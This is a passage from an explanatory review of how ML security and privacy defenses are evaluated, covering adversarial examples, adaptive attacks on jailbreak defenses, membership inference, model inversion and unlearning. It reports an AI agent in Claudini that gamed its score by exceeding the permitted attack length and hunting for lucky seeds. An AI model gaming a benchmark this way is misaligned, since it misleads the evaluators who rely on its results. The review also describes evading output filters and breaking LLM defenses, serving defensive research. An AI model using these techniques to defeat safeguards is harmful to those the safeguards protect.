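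*APEX* (2026), which proposes a defense for AI agents, reports trying AutoDojo in one setting, where it did little better than the original attacks. The paper sensibly leaves this result out of its adaptive tests because AutoDojo challenged the defense so little, and notes that other attacks might do better.

Inventors could also misuse an agent by revising their defense until the agent fails to break it. The agent can adapt its attack to each revision, but this process still favors defenses whose weaknesses the agent tends to miss. A different agent, or a person, should attack the final version.

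Agents also make mistakes in their own attack code. In *AutoAdvExBench*, one agent faced a component that blocked gradients, so it wrote a substitute gradient that returned the sum of the image's pixels. The code ran but gave the attack no useful direction, and a careless reader could have mistaken the attack's failure for robustness. Planting an adversarial example, as Zimmermann and colleagues do, is a good way to catch such mistakes.

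Errors can exaggerate an attack's success too. When one of the agents in *Claudini* ran out of real improvements, it lengthened the attack text beyond the permitted limit and searched for lucky random seeds. Its score improved sharply on the training task but not on the held-out one. An evaluator should hide some test cases from the agent, and check the budget and the final predictions with a separate program the agent cannot edit.

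## Why weak evaluations kept being published

Conferences published defenses tested against weak attacks long before agents wrote any of those attacks, and they continued to do so after most researchers had accepted that defenses must be tested against adaptive ones. Tramèr and colleagues report that almost none of the defenses Carlini and Wagner re-examined in 2017 had been tested against an adaptive attack, compared with about a third in the 2018 study of ICLR papers and nearly all by 2020. These figures are rough because the researchers who attacked the defenses chose which papers to study.

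In 2017, researchers who proposed defenses usually didn't test them with adaptive attacks. By 2020 they usually did, but the attacks were too weak, and all thirteen defenses from 2020 still failed against stronger ones. Tramèr and colleagues called the problem "methodological rather than technical" because stronger techniques were already well known.

### Attacking one's own work

In the 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman's warning that the easiest person to fool is yourself. Researchers who have worked hard to make a defense resist attacks must then try just as hard to break it, and if they succeed, they usually have no paper to publish. Once five attacks have failed, they have a publishable result and little reason to try a sixth that could invalidate it.

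Flawed defenses would be published even if every inventor tested carefully. Suppose 100 research groups each invent a defense that doesn't work. If their own attacks expose half of the flaws, the groups submit 50 flawed papers. If the attacks expose 90%, the groups submit only ten, but each paper describes an adaptive attack that failed. Inventors could therefore have improved how they test their work even though all thirteen defenses failed. The size of any improvement is unknown because nobody counts the defenses that inventors abandon.

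Researchers proposing defenses also had little guidance on designing attacks to test them. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that this is partly why so many reused an attack built for an earlier defense. Attack papers typically presented the final attack without the reasoning that led to it. Their 2020 study provided that reasoning, but weak evaluations have continued to appear, so a lack of guidance can't be the whole explanation.

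### A bug that looked like robustness

A bug in an attack often makes it weaker, which makes the defense look stronger. People tend to look for bugs when a result disappoints them, but a failed attack is the result a defense's inventor wants, so the inventor is less likely to look for one.

Sabre, the defense mentioned earlier that Carlini broke by correcting one line of code, appeared in 2024 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (S&P), a leading computer-security conference. Its inventors reported that attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded only 11% of the time. According to *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024), correcting that line in the inventors' attack code reduced Sabre's robust accuracy to 0%.

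The inventors had released their code, so an outsider could find the faulty line. Anyone who read only the paper would have seen that an attack failed, but not why.

### What reviewers can see

A paper might report 60% accuracy after 100 steps of PGD. That number can come from a fairly robust model or from a broken attack on a useless defense. To find out which, a reviewer would have to run the code or ask for one of the tests described earlier.

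*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) argues that machine-learning conferences cannot expect this much of reviewers, who are unpaid and have only a few weeks. NeurIPS received more than 27,000 submissions in 2025, a tenfold increase in less than a decade, and the number of qualified reviewers has grown much more slowly. The best reviewers can win free registration, and conferences can reject the papers of people who review badly, though they seldom do. The paper acknowledges that some of its case rests on anecdotes and personal experience, because little formal research exists on how the field handles errors after publication.

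Reviewers' lack of time is a poor excuse for accepting some of these papers. AI-Guardian, the defense that Carlini attacked with GPT-4's help, appeared at S&P in 2023. Its inventors reported that an attacker who could replace the central 90% of an image still succeeded less than 15% of the time, which would require the classifier to ignore the middle of the picture. On MNIST, one attack succeeded 20% of the time with a budget of 0.75 and less than 10% with a budget of 1.0, although a larger budget can't leave an attacker worse off. The defense also depended on a secret pattern, but its inventors did not try to extract it by querying the model.

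The 2019 checklist covers all three problems, and a reviewer could have noticed them without running any code. Carlini suggested that the research community, and S&P in particular, develop better review processes. A year later, the same conference accepted the Sabre paper, which reported higher accuracy with an attack than without one. GPT-4 identified the paper's flaws when given a checklist.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

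Other claims look much more plausible. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) bases part of its defense on the small, constant movements of the human eye, which show the brain many slightly different versions of the same object. The defense imitates this by making noisy copies of each image.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported robust accuracy comparable to the top three models on the public CIFAR-10 leaderboard, without the extra computation of adversarial training. They also proposed that a model will be robust if attacks on it typically produce changes people can interpret, as attacks on their model did. The table compares their results with those of Zhang and colleagues, all at a budget of 8/255.

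| Model and attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper, AutoAttack | 72% | 48% |
| Original paper with adversarial training added, AutoAttack | 78% | 51% |
| Trained with the released code, AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| The same, adaptive attack based on PGD | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| The same, adaptive attack based on AutoPGD | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| The same, best of the two adaptive attacks on each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

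Existing tests would have revealed the problem before publication. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the model's loss around an image, they found sharp spikes that would trap a gradient search. They also ran the binarization test, in which the original attack found the planted adversarial example only 60% of the time, below the usual pass mark of 95%.

Zhang and colleagues could run their adaptive attack only on models trained with the public code, because Fort and Lakshminarayanan did not release their larger models or the adversarially trained ones. The attack does not directly refute the 72% and 78% figures, but those figures come from the same evaluation that overestimated the public version's robustness by about 50 points, which is a good reason to distrust them.

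### The attackers' own bug

In November 2024, the first version of Zhang and colleagues' evaluation reported that the defense had almost no robustness. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes how Fort found a mistake in the attack code. He wrote his own version of the attack, tracked the size of the changes, and could not reproduce the result. He then read the attackers' code and found that the changes added up from one round to the next, reaching about 16 levels after two rounds and 24 after three. With the default of 20 rounds, they could reach 160 levels. The attackers acknowledged the error in December.

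Sabre's inventors made a mistake that helped their defense, and Zhang and colleagues made one that helped their attack. Both teams probably got about the result they expected, and so had little reason to look for a bug. But a mistake that helps an attack is much easier to catch, because anyone who has the altered images can measure how far each pixel moved. To catch a mistake that weakens an attack, someone has to find the faulty code or build a better attack.

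Fort still disputes part of the conclusion. He attacked a stronger version of the defense within the proper budget and reported a preliminary result of more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100. This figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy and comes from one of the defense's inventors, so it needs the same scrutiny as the original results.

His other objection is that some successful attacks change what the picture shows. At a lecture, he displayed altered images of a house, which the model had labeled "road", and of the sea, which it had labeled "mountain". The audience chose from a short list of labels and mostly agreed with the model. If this happened often, the standard test would count reasonable answers as mistakes. Two images and a short list of options are weak evidence that it happens often, and Zhang and colleagues found that only some of their own perturbations were recognizable.

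### Few people check

Athalye's team took five times as long to rebuild the ICLR 2018 defenses as to attack them, so working code would have saved about five-sixths of their total time. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that ten papers proposed new defenses for every one that re-evaluated existing defenses.

Breaking a single defense also earns little credit. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini and colleagues write that academics typically don't count it as a research contribution, so attackers tend to publish breaks in batches of eight, nine, ten or thirteen. A flawed defense may therefore go unchallenged until someone has found enough others to include in the same paper. *AutoAdvExBench* counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later work showed to be ineffective, while its search of ten years of papers found 1,652 that might propose a defense. Even allowing for false matches,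 most published defenses have probably never been attacked by outside researchers.

People who rely on a defense paper may not learn that the defense has been broken. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the largest machine-learning conferences have no editorial board that can retract a flawed paper, and usually no way to attach a correction. One critique of a well-known paper on why adversarial examples exist has 2% as many citations as the original. Some of that gap is normal because people who use an idea cite its source more often than its critics. But a researcher who finds only the original paper may compare a new defense with a figure that others have already refuted.

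### The same pattern with language models

Most of the twelve language-model defenses mentioned earlier had looked almost unbreakable until adaptive attacks got past all twelve in October 2025. Much of this field had repeated the mistake of 2017. Researchers typically tested such defenses with a fixed list of harmful prompts or with weak search methods designed without the defense in mind.

Strong tests were also harder to run on language models than on image classifiers. The inventor of an image defense can search for attacks automatically, but Rando and colleagues observed in early 2025 that people still found stronger attacks on language models than programs did. A thorough evaluation of a language model therefore required skilled people to invent attacks by hand, which made it easier to settle for a weak one. Automated attacks have since improved, as the previous section described.

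### Do the remedies work?

Releasing code helps outsiders correct a bad claim but does little to prevent one. Code for all thirteen defenses in the 2020 study was public or supplied on request, yet all thirteen evaluations were too weak. Sabre and "Ensemble everything everywhere" also had public code, which made both defenses much easier to break. Released code becomes less useful as software ages, and most of the code that Carlini and colleagues tried for *AutoAdvExBench* no longer ran.

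Requiring a section on adaptive attacks has had disappointing results. By 2020, nearly all researchers proposing defenses included adaptive attacks, but the attacks were often poor. A token effort would be less likely to suffice if researchers had to show that their attack can find a planted adversarial example. The evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere" would have failed this test, though some flawed evaluations pass it.

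The best evidence for independent re-evaluation comes from the same defense, which two teams attacked separately before combining their work. Their final results differed by only about 2 points. Fort, who had the strongest motive to find an error in the first attack, found one within weeks. There seems to be no comparable evidence on paying people to re-evaluate defenses, though payment would address the problem that researchers get little credit for breaking one defense.

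Schaeffer and colleagues want conferences to give that credit by creating a track for "refutations and critiques". Conferences would link each accepted critique to the paper it criticizes, and that paper's authors could take part in the review. They compare the proposed track to the one NeurIPS created for papers on datasets and benchmarks, which had also struggled under the ordinary review criteria.

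One objection to a separate track is that important critiques already get published, and in this field they often do. ICML accepted the 2018 study and NeurIPS the 2020 one. But both broke many defenses at once, and the track would help most with papers that break only one. Another objection is that a refutation can be wrong and unfairly discredit good work. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the first attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" as an example. Fort's correction supports their suggestion to involve the original authors.

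NeurIPS has taken a smaller step by making the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026) an official track this year. The challenge invites researchers to check published results, and it accepted 16 papers for presentation on December 10.

However, a reproducibility study can miss the main fault in these evaluations. Zhang and colleagues first retrained "Ensemble everything everywhere" with the official code and ran the original attack, and their results matched those its inventors had posted with the code. If they had stopped there, they would have confirmed the claimed robustness. To test a defense, a re-evaluator also has to try attacks that its inventors did not.

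## Testing defenses against training-data leakage

A trained model can reveal information about the records it learned from. Researchers have proposed many defenses against this leakage, but evaluations of them have failed in much the same way as evaluations of defenses against adversarial examples. Researchers tested their own defenses with attacks that weren't designed around how the defenses worked, and others later found far more leakage.

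### Membership inference

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts how cancer patients will react to a drug. Anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that the person has cancer.

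Training lowers a model's loss on its training records, so the simplest attack computes the loss on a record and guesses that it was in the training set (a "member") if the loss is below some threshold. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tested this attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier with equal numbers of members and non-members. The attack was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the attack rates as most likely to be members, only 48% were members. The attack was good at recognizing non-members, which does little to violate anyone's privacy.

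Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack flags as members, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags as members. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 members and 10,000 non-members, using a threshold at which the attack flags only 10 non-members, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If the attack also flags 840 members, its true-positive rate is 8.4%, and 840 of the 850 examples it flags are members. Random guessing would flag about 10 examples in each group. The simple loss attack had a true-positive rate of 0% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

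### The likelihood-ratio attack

A single loss threshold is a poor test of whether a model trained on a record, because some records are easier to classify than others. A model may have a low loss on a typical photograph of a truck that it has never seen, but on an unusual one, its loss may be low only if it trained on that photograph. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA) therefore estimates the expected loss on each record both with and without that record in the training data.

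1. Train many "shadow models" that imitate the target model, each on a random sample of similar data. Include the truck in the training data of half of them.
2. Ask each shadow model for its confidence $p$ that the image is a truck, and convert it to $\phi(p)=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Confidences bunch up near 0 and 1, but the converted scores roughly follow a bell curve.
3. Fit one bell curve to the scores from models that trained on the truck and another to the scores from models that did not. Each curve needs only a mean $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$.
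4. Get the target model's score on the truck, $\phi_{\text{obs}}$, and compute how much better the first curve explains it than the second:

$$\Lambda=\frac{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}}\mid\mu_{\text{in}},\sigma^2_{\text{in}})}{\mathcal{N}(\phi_{\text{obs}}\mid\mu_{\text{out}},\sigma^2_{\text{out}})}$$

5. Guess "member" if $\Lambda$ exceeds a threshold chosen to keep false positives rare.

A target model that is 99% confident gets a score of about 4.6. If the curves have means of 5 for models trained on the truck and 2 for models that weren't, each with a standard deviation of 1, that score is about 27 times as likely if the target model trained on the truck. For an easier image with means of 5 and 4.5, the same score is about equally likely either way, so the attacker learns almost nothing.

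With 256 shadow models, LiRA identified 8.4% of members on CIFAR-10 at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The best earlier attack that Carlini and colleagues tested identified 2.2%. The gap in plain accuracy was much smaller, with LiRA at 63.8% compared with about 60%.

Such results may be too pessimistic. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that researchers often overstated LiRA's success by attacking models that were overconfident on their training data. They found that the attack's success closely follows the ratio of a model's loss on new data to its loss on training data.

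### Disguised confidence scores

Early defenses often disguised the confidence scores that attackers relied on. Attackers at the time typically trained a classifier to tell members of the training set from non-members by these scores. *MemGuard* (Jia, Salem and colleagues, 2019) used adversarial examples as a defense, adding noise to the scores so that this classifier did no better than random guessing. The defender computes the noise against their own attack classifier and expects it to transfer to the attacker's. The noise never changes which label has the highest score, so the model's accuracy stays the same.

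When MemGuard's inventors tested it against six attacks, the attacks were right about 50% of the time. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, found that four of the six ignored the defense. The other two accounted for noise in general, by rounding the scores or adversarially training the attack classifier, but not for how MemGuard chooses its noise. Song and Mittal recommend training the shadow models with the defense in place, so that the attacker learns what defended scores look like.

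A much cruder attack also works. It guesses "member" whenever the model gives the right label. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\text{training accuracy}-\text{test accuracy}}{2}$$

One model protected by MemGuard was trained on Texas hospital records. It correctly classified 99.95% of its training records and 51.77% of new ones. The "gap attack" guesses that a record was in the training data if the model classifies it correctly, so on an equal mix of training and new records it should be right about 74% of the time. Song and Mittal measured 74.2%, with or without MemGuard. The MemGuard paper had reported 50.3% for its best attack.

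Choquette-Choo and colleagues built stronger attacks that also need only the predicted label. Training records tend to need larger changes than other records before the model labels them differently, so the attacker can use an adversarial-example search to measure the change needed. A simpler version queries the model on noisy copies of the record and counts how many it labels correctly. The table shows this version's accuracy with 10,000 queries per record.

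| Training data | Score attack, no defense | Score attack, MemGuard | Gap attack, MemGuard | Noise attack, MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 92.6% | 50.0% | 72.1% | 89.2% |
| Purchases | 86.1% | 50.0% | 67.1% | 87.4% |
| Texas hospitals | 84.0% | 50.0% | 73.9% | 80.3% |
| Adult (census) | 59.9% | 50.0% | 58.7% | 58.7% |

Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this kind of defense "confidence masking", by analogy with gradient masking. They suggest that a score-based attack doing much worse than the gap attack is a warning sign, like those for adversarial examples. An attacker who sees the scores also sees the label, so they should never do worse than one who sees only the label.

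These models had heavily memorized their small training datasets, so the high percentages are a poor guide to leakage from better-trained models. The percentages are still good evidence against MemGuard, because its inventors had used similar models.

### When an average hides one person

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, identified three common pitfalls in later evaluations:

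- They averaged an attack's success over a whole dataset, which can hide severe leakage of a few records.
- They used weak attacks, or attacks that did not fit the defense.
- They compared the defense with poorly tuned versions of differentially private training, the standard method with a mathematical guarantee.

An invented "name-and-shame" defense shows why averages mislead. It releases a single bit instead of a useful model. The bit is 1 if one particular person's record was in the training data and 0 if not, so it fully exposes that person but reveals nothing about anyone else.

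Suppose an evaluator tests it on 50,000 records, half of them members chosen at random. For the other 49,999, the attacker can only guess. If the named person is a member, identifying them raises the true-positive rate by at most 1 in 25,000. The person is a member only half the time, so the average gain is about 1 in 50,000. In general, for a dataset $D$,

$$\text{TPR}\le\text{FPR}+\frac{1}{|D|}$$

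where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. The attack therefore beats random guessing by at most 0.002 percentage points. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, its true-positive rate is at most 0.102%, and the defense looks almost perfectly private. Adding more records makes it look even better. For the named person, the true-positive rate is 100% with no false positives.

Ordinary models also expose some records far more than others. Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 models trained on random halves of the data to measure each image's risk separately. LiRA identified about 4% of members overall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, but identified the most vulnerable image 99.9% of the time. The most exposed images included a bird on a car, a boat on land and people labeled "truck".

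Few researchers can train 20,000 models for every defense, so Aerni and colleagues planted canaries, records designed to be about as vulnerable as the most exposed real ones. They trained 64 models per defense, each on 49,500 ordinary images and a random half of 500 canaries. Each model served as the target once, with the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, about half of them on non-members, so a false-positive rate of 0.1% means about 16 errors.

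Canaries have to be unusual in different ways. If all 500 were images of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land and could classify them without memorizing any one of them. Images with random wrong labels are a good default, because a model can't learn a general rule for random labels.

### Five defenses and a baseline

Aerni and colleagues studied five defenses. They wrote new attacks for two of them and used ordinary LiRA on the other three, with canaries chosen to suit each defense.

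- **HAMP** trains a model to be less confident and then replaces its scores with random ones in the same order. This is confidence masking again, so the attack used only labels. It checked whether the model classified 18 shifted or flipped copies of an image correctly.
- **RelaxLoss** keeps the training loss from falling below a chosen level. Mislabeled images were enough to expose it.
- **SELENA** trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data. A final model then learns the label of each record only from models that did not train on that record. The canaries were mislabeled images with a duplicate elsewhere in the data.
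- **Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD)** trains the released model on synthetic images labeled by a private model. The canaries were mislabeled images.
- **Self-supervised learning (SSL)** trains most of the network without labels, by teaching it to give similar outputs for altered copies of the same image. The attack measured this similarity directly, which is higher for training images. Wrong labels barely affect such a network, so the canaries were photographs from another dataset, ImageNet.

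SELENA's inventors proved that its group of models reveals nothing about a record if an attacker queries them only on that record. But the final model also learns from similar records. If a truck labeled "frog" has a near-duplicate in the data, models that trained on the mislabeled truck help label the duplicate, so the wrong label reaches the final model. The inventors considered such pairs unlikely in practice, but Aerni and colleagues found some in CIFAR-10.

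The baseline was DP-SGD, a version of ordinary training that limits each record's influence. At every step, it computes a separate gradient for each record, shrinks any gradient above a fixed length, and adds random noise to the total before updating the weights. With enough noise, this gives differential privacy, a guarantee that applies to every record and every attack:

$$\text{TPR}\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR}+\delta$$

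Here $\varepsilon$ measures privacy loss, not the perturbation budget of earlier sections, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance, such as 0.00001. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, $\varepsilon=1$ limits the true-positive rate to about 0.27%. With $\varepsilon=8$, the limit is above 100%, so the formula guarantees no protection at that rate. To match the other defenses' accuracy, Aerni and colleagues added so little noise that $\varepsilon$ was above 1,000. This gave up any meaningful guarantee, so they tested DP-SGD as an unproven defense, like the others.

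The table gives true-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The standard test ran ordinary LiRA on typical images, and the new test ran the chosen attack on canaries.

| Defense | Standard test | New test | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| SELENA | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| DFKD | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| SSL (SimCLR version) | 5.8% | 40.6% | 88.1% |
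| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| No defense | 13.4% | 100.0% | 94.1% |

The five defenses leaked 7 to 56 times as much in the new test as in the standard one, with a typical defense leaking roughly ten times as much. DFKD looked the most private of the five in the standard test but was the second worst in the new one. Supporters of methods like DFKD, which use synthetic images, had sometimes argued that the methods were private by showing that these images did not look like the training data.

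Much of the increase comes from measuring the most exposed records instead of typical ones. The tailored attacks on HAMP and SSL raised leakage about threefold on typical images, and the canaries account for the rest of the increase for those two defenses. Both tests used the same attack on the other three defenses. Even DP-SGD leaked about four times as much in the new test, so the choice of records mattered at least as much as adapting the attack.

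None of the five defenses matched DP-SGD at similar accuracy. HAMP, the best of them, leaked ten times as much as the medium-accuracy version of DP-SGD. But SELENA and DFKD were more accurate than either version of DP-SGD in the table. When Aerni and colleagues pushed DP-SGD to 91.8% accuracy, its leakage rose to 63.2%, higher than SELENA's at 92.9% accuracy. They suspect the last few points of accuracy require a model to memorize unusual examples. They tested only CIFAR-10, so the ranking could differ on other data.

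### Reconstructing faces

Model inversion attacks try to reconstruct what a model has learned about its training data, such as the face of a person it can recognize. The standard attack adjusts the input to a face-generating model until the target model recognizes the generated face as that person. A separate classifier, the evaluator, then checks whether the face really resembles the person.

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) found in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* that researchers had usually tested defenses with this attack's published settings. Smith and colleagues replaced its loss function and raised its learning rate tenfold. On a standard set of faces, the share of successful reconstructions rose from 10.5% to 69.2% against the NegLS defense, from 40.1% to 87.3% against Trap-MID, and from 82.3% to 96.9% against a model with no defense. Across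 the practical defenses and ordinary training methods they tried on these faces, leakage increased by a factor of 1.16 to 6.59.

These attacks are only partly adaptive by the strict definition. One of the new losses uses an idea from NegLS, but Smith and colleagues ran the same two variants on every model and reported the best result. Attacks designed for each specific defense might do better.

The measured leakage also depends on the evaluator. For one adversarially trained model, the usual evaluator recognized 43.0% of the reconstructed faces, while an adversarially trained evaluator recognized 90.1% of the same images. For the undefended model, switching from the usual evaluator to the adversarially trained one lowered the share from 82.3% to 46.3%. An evaluator seems to recognize faces best when it relies on the same kinds of features as the target model, so neither score is the true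 amount of leakage.

This work also suggests that privacy and robustness can conflict. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, found that three inversion defenses reduced leakage roughly in proportion to how much more vulnerable they made models to adversarial examples. They then trained a model to rely on features that attackers can easily disturb, and the rate of successful reconstructions fell from 84% to 6.5%. A robust model relies more on features that people can see, which may make its training faces easier to reconstruct. The evidence comes from face recognition and may not apply to membership inference.

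### Unlearning and memorized text

Machine unlearning is meant to remove the influence of particular data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch, for example after someone asks a company to delete their records. Ideally, the resulting model would be equivalent to one never trained on that data. Many methods for language models instead train the model to stop giving certain answers, and researchers check this with a fixed set of questions.

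Tests of unlearning often miss knowledge that remains in the model. *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) reviews work in which supposedly forgotten material came back after someone rephrased or translated the question, trained the model a little more, or stored its weights at lower precision. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) cites a model that scored 29.9% on a four-choice test after unlearning hazardous biology, close to guessing. After training on five examples of material it was supposed to keep, it scored 62.4%, almost the 64.4% it had scored before unlearning.

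*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (2024) adapted LiRA, a membership inference attack, to unlearning, with a separate decision rule for each record. It detected much more leakage than a simpler attack for every unlearning method tested. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) applies adaptive attacks to prompts by rewriting failed questions and retrying them.

An attack on unlearning can exaggerate leakage by teaching the model what it had forgotten. Feng and colleagues trained a small model on quiz questions about some invented authors, and it got better at questions about other invented authors it had never seen. The questions evidently contained clues to each other's answers. An evaluator can control for this by running the same attack on a model that never learned the material.

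An attack prompt may also contain the answers it appears to extract from the model. One attack used a 100-token prompt, which can carry about 1,500 bits, enough to contain the roughly 1,430 bits of answers it recovered. The attackers had optimized the prompt on fewer than ten questions, so it probably did not contain most of the answers, but the attack's success alone can't rule that out.

One way to test for memorized text is to search for the shortest prompt that makes the model produce a passage exactly. This limits the risk that the prompt itself supplies the passage. If 10 tokens produce a 100-token passage, the prompt is too short to spell out the text, so most of it must come from the model. Feng and colleagues report that, by this measure, an attempt to make a model forget the Harry Potter books left its memorization of them unchanged.

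An output filter that blocks exact copies of training text leaves the memorized text in the model. An attacker who knows the rule can ask for the passage in capital letters or with a number after each word, so that the output no longer matches. Testing the filter only with requests for exact copies would repeat the mistake made in evaluating MemGuard, because exact copies are what the filter was designed to block.

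### Differences from adversarial examples

Differential privacy's guarantee covers every training record and every attack, including attacks that nobody has invented yet, whereas a robustness certificate for an image classifier usually covers one image and one kind of change. However, differential privacy reduces accuracy. Aerni and colleagues note that on CIFAR-10, current methods can't combine even a moderate guarantee, with $\varepsilon$ up to 8, with high accuracy. An unproven defense therefore needs to offer a clear advantage over DP-SGD, such as better accuracy at the same measured leakage. Attacks are still useful for checking the guarantee, because an attack that succeeds more often than the guarantee allows reveals an error in the proof or the code.

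An attacker who guesses that a person's record was in the training data usually can't check the guess, whereas one who alters an image can often see whether the classifier got it wrong. The guess is therefore of little use unless the attack rarely flags records that weren't in the training data.

Finally, a leak harms particular people. The owner of a classifier can weigh its average error rate against the harm its mistakes cause, but a patient whose record leaks gains nothing from the privacy of other patients. Song and Mittal found that adversarial regularization, a defense that trains a model to fool a membership classifier, lowered the average privacy risk on a set of shopping records but raised it for a few shoppers. *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* raises the question of whether an unlearning method should count as successful if it consistently makes a small group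 worse off.

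## Whether worst-case testing is too pessimistic for deployed systems

Most of the evaluations described so far give the attacker the model's weights, full knowledge of the defense and unlimited computing time. People who run deployed systems object that few real attackers are in this position. Someone trying to get spam past a filter has no gradients to follow, may lose their account after a few failed attempts, and can often succeed with a cruder trick. If they are right, researchers may be rejecting defenses that would stop most real attackers.

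Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, blame worst-case testing for stalled progress on defenses. They complain that reviewers expect a defense to be almost perfect, even against future attacks, but accept attack papers with implausible assumptions. Their example is a published attack on software that looks for suspicious access to hospital records. The attacker is a doctor or nurse who has the detection model and knows some or all of the hospital's access log. Even 30% of one week's log is almost 25,000 entries, while a doctor who works every day sees about 140 patients a week. Someone in the IT department might have both the model and the log, but could then bypass the detector altogether.

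### What real attackers do

The best-known evidence that worst-case testing is too pessimistic comes from *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), which argues that attackers mostly guess. The researchers searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They then studied a security company's phishing detector, which could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages in July 2022. Most of these pages were unlike the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the attackers had used tricks known for decades.

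The pages the detector was uncertain about are good evidence that simple tricks still work, but weaker evidence that no attackers use gradients. A well-made adversarial example would leave the detector confident that the page was harmless, so it would not be among them. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge they can't prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

They also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Facebook's spam filter is harder to probe. It has four layers, some of which don't use machine learning, and the first ones are meant to stop attackers who send many queries. The filter's response can also be delayed, so a spammer may not learn what triggered it.

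Companies have not treated adversarial examples as urgent. Kathrin Grosse and colleagues asked hundreds of practitioners about countermeasures in 2022, and Apruzzese and colleagues summarize the general response as "Why do so?" But they also cite interviews in which most developers did not know enough to secure their systems. What companies prioritize is therefore a poor guide to how vulnerable they are.

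The objection that worst-case testing is too pessimistic is still common. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies it to systems that monitor networks for intruders. Outsiders can neither see such a system's weights nor query it, and the paper considers blind changes to network traffic the most practical attack.

### Three questions in one dispute

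The objection that worst-case testing is too pessimistic combines three claims that need different answers: that real attackers know less than researchers assume, that they put in less effort, and that they don't need to keep their changes small.

An adaptive attacker doesn't have to know the model's weights, so researchers can claim that their defense is robust against attackers who can't see the weights and can make only a few queries. Much of Eykholt and colleagues' criticism applies to the habit of assuming white-box access, not to adaptive testing itself.

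An adaptive attacker does not need gradients either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who tries random changes to a file and keeps the best one. The phishing experts in the 2021 contest also adapted to a detector, using their own judgment instead of an algorithm.

Under the third claim, the attacker is stronger. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for real situations that matched the usual assumptions about what an attacker may submit. They found examples for every kind of attacker except the one closest to the standard test.

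| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody could notice | No convincing example |
| A given input with visible changes but the same content | An illegal stream of a boxing match |
| Anything that looks like a real input | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries the required content | Spam or malware |
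| Anything at all | Fooling face recognition on a stolen phone |

Researchers often justified their work with the example of an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could knock the sign over instead, which takes no expertise and always works.

They also attacked Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST network without limiting the size of the change. Altering only the background around each digit reduced accuracy to 0%. Without access to the weights, they caused a mistake in a median of six queries by drawing randomly oriented lines across the image. The network has held up well under the standard test, which limits attacks to a perturbation budget, but that test was too optimistic for an attacker who can make visible changes.

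In more recent work, Zhang and colleagues showed a case where small changes do matter. They altered eight photographs of well-documented events, such as the Apollo 11 moon landing, so that public image models associated them with the words "fake news". They then asked six commercial models whether each event was real. The models called the events fake between 37.5% and 100% of the time. The changes had to be small because a large change would reveal the attack. A person who asks an AI model to check a photograph that looks ordinary has little reason to doubt the answer.

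### Testing against a weaker attacker

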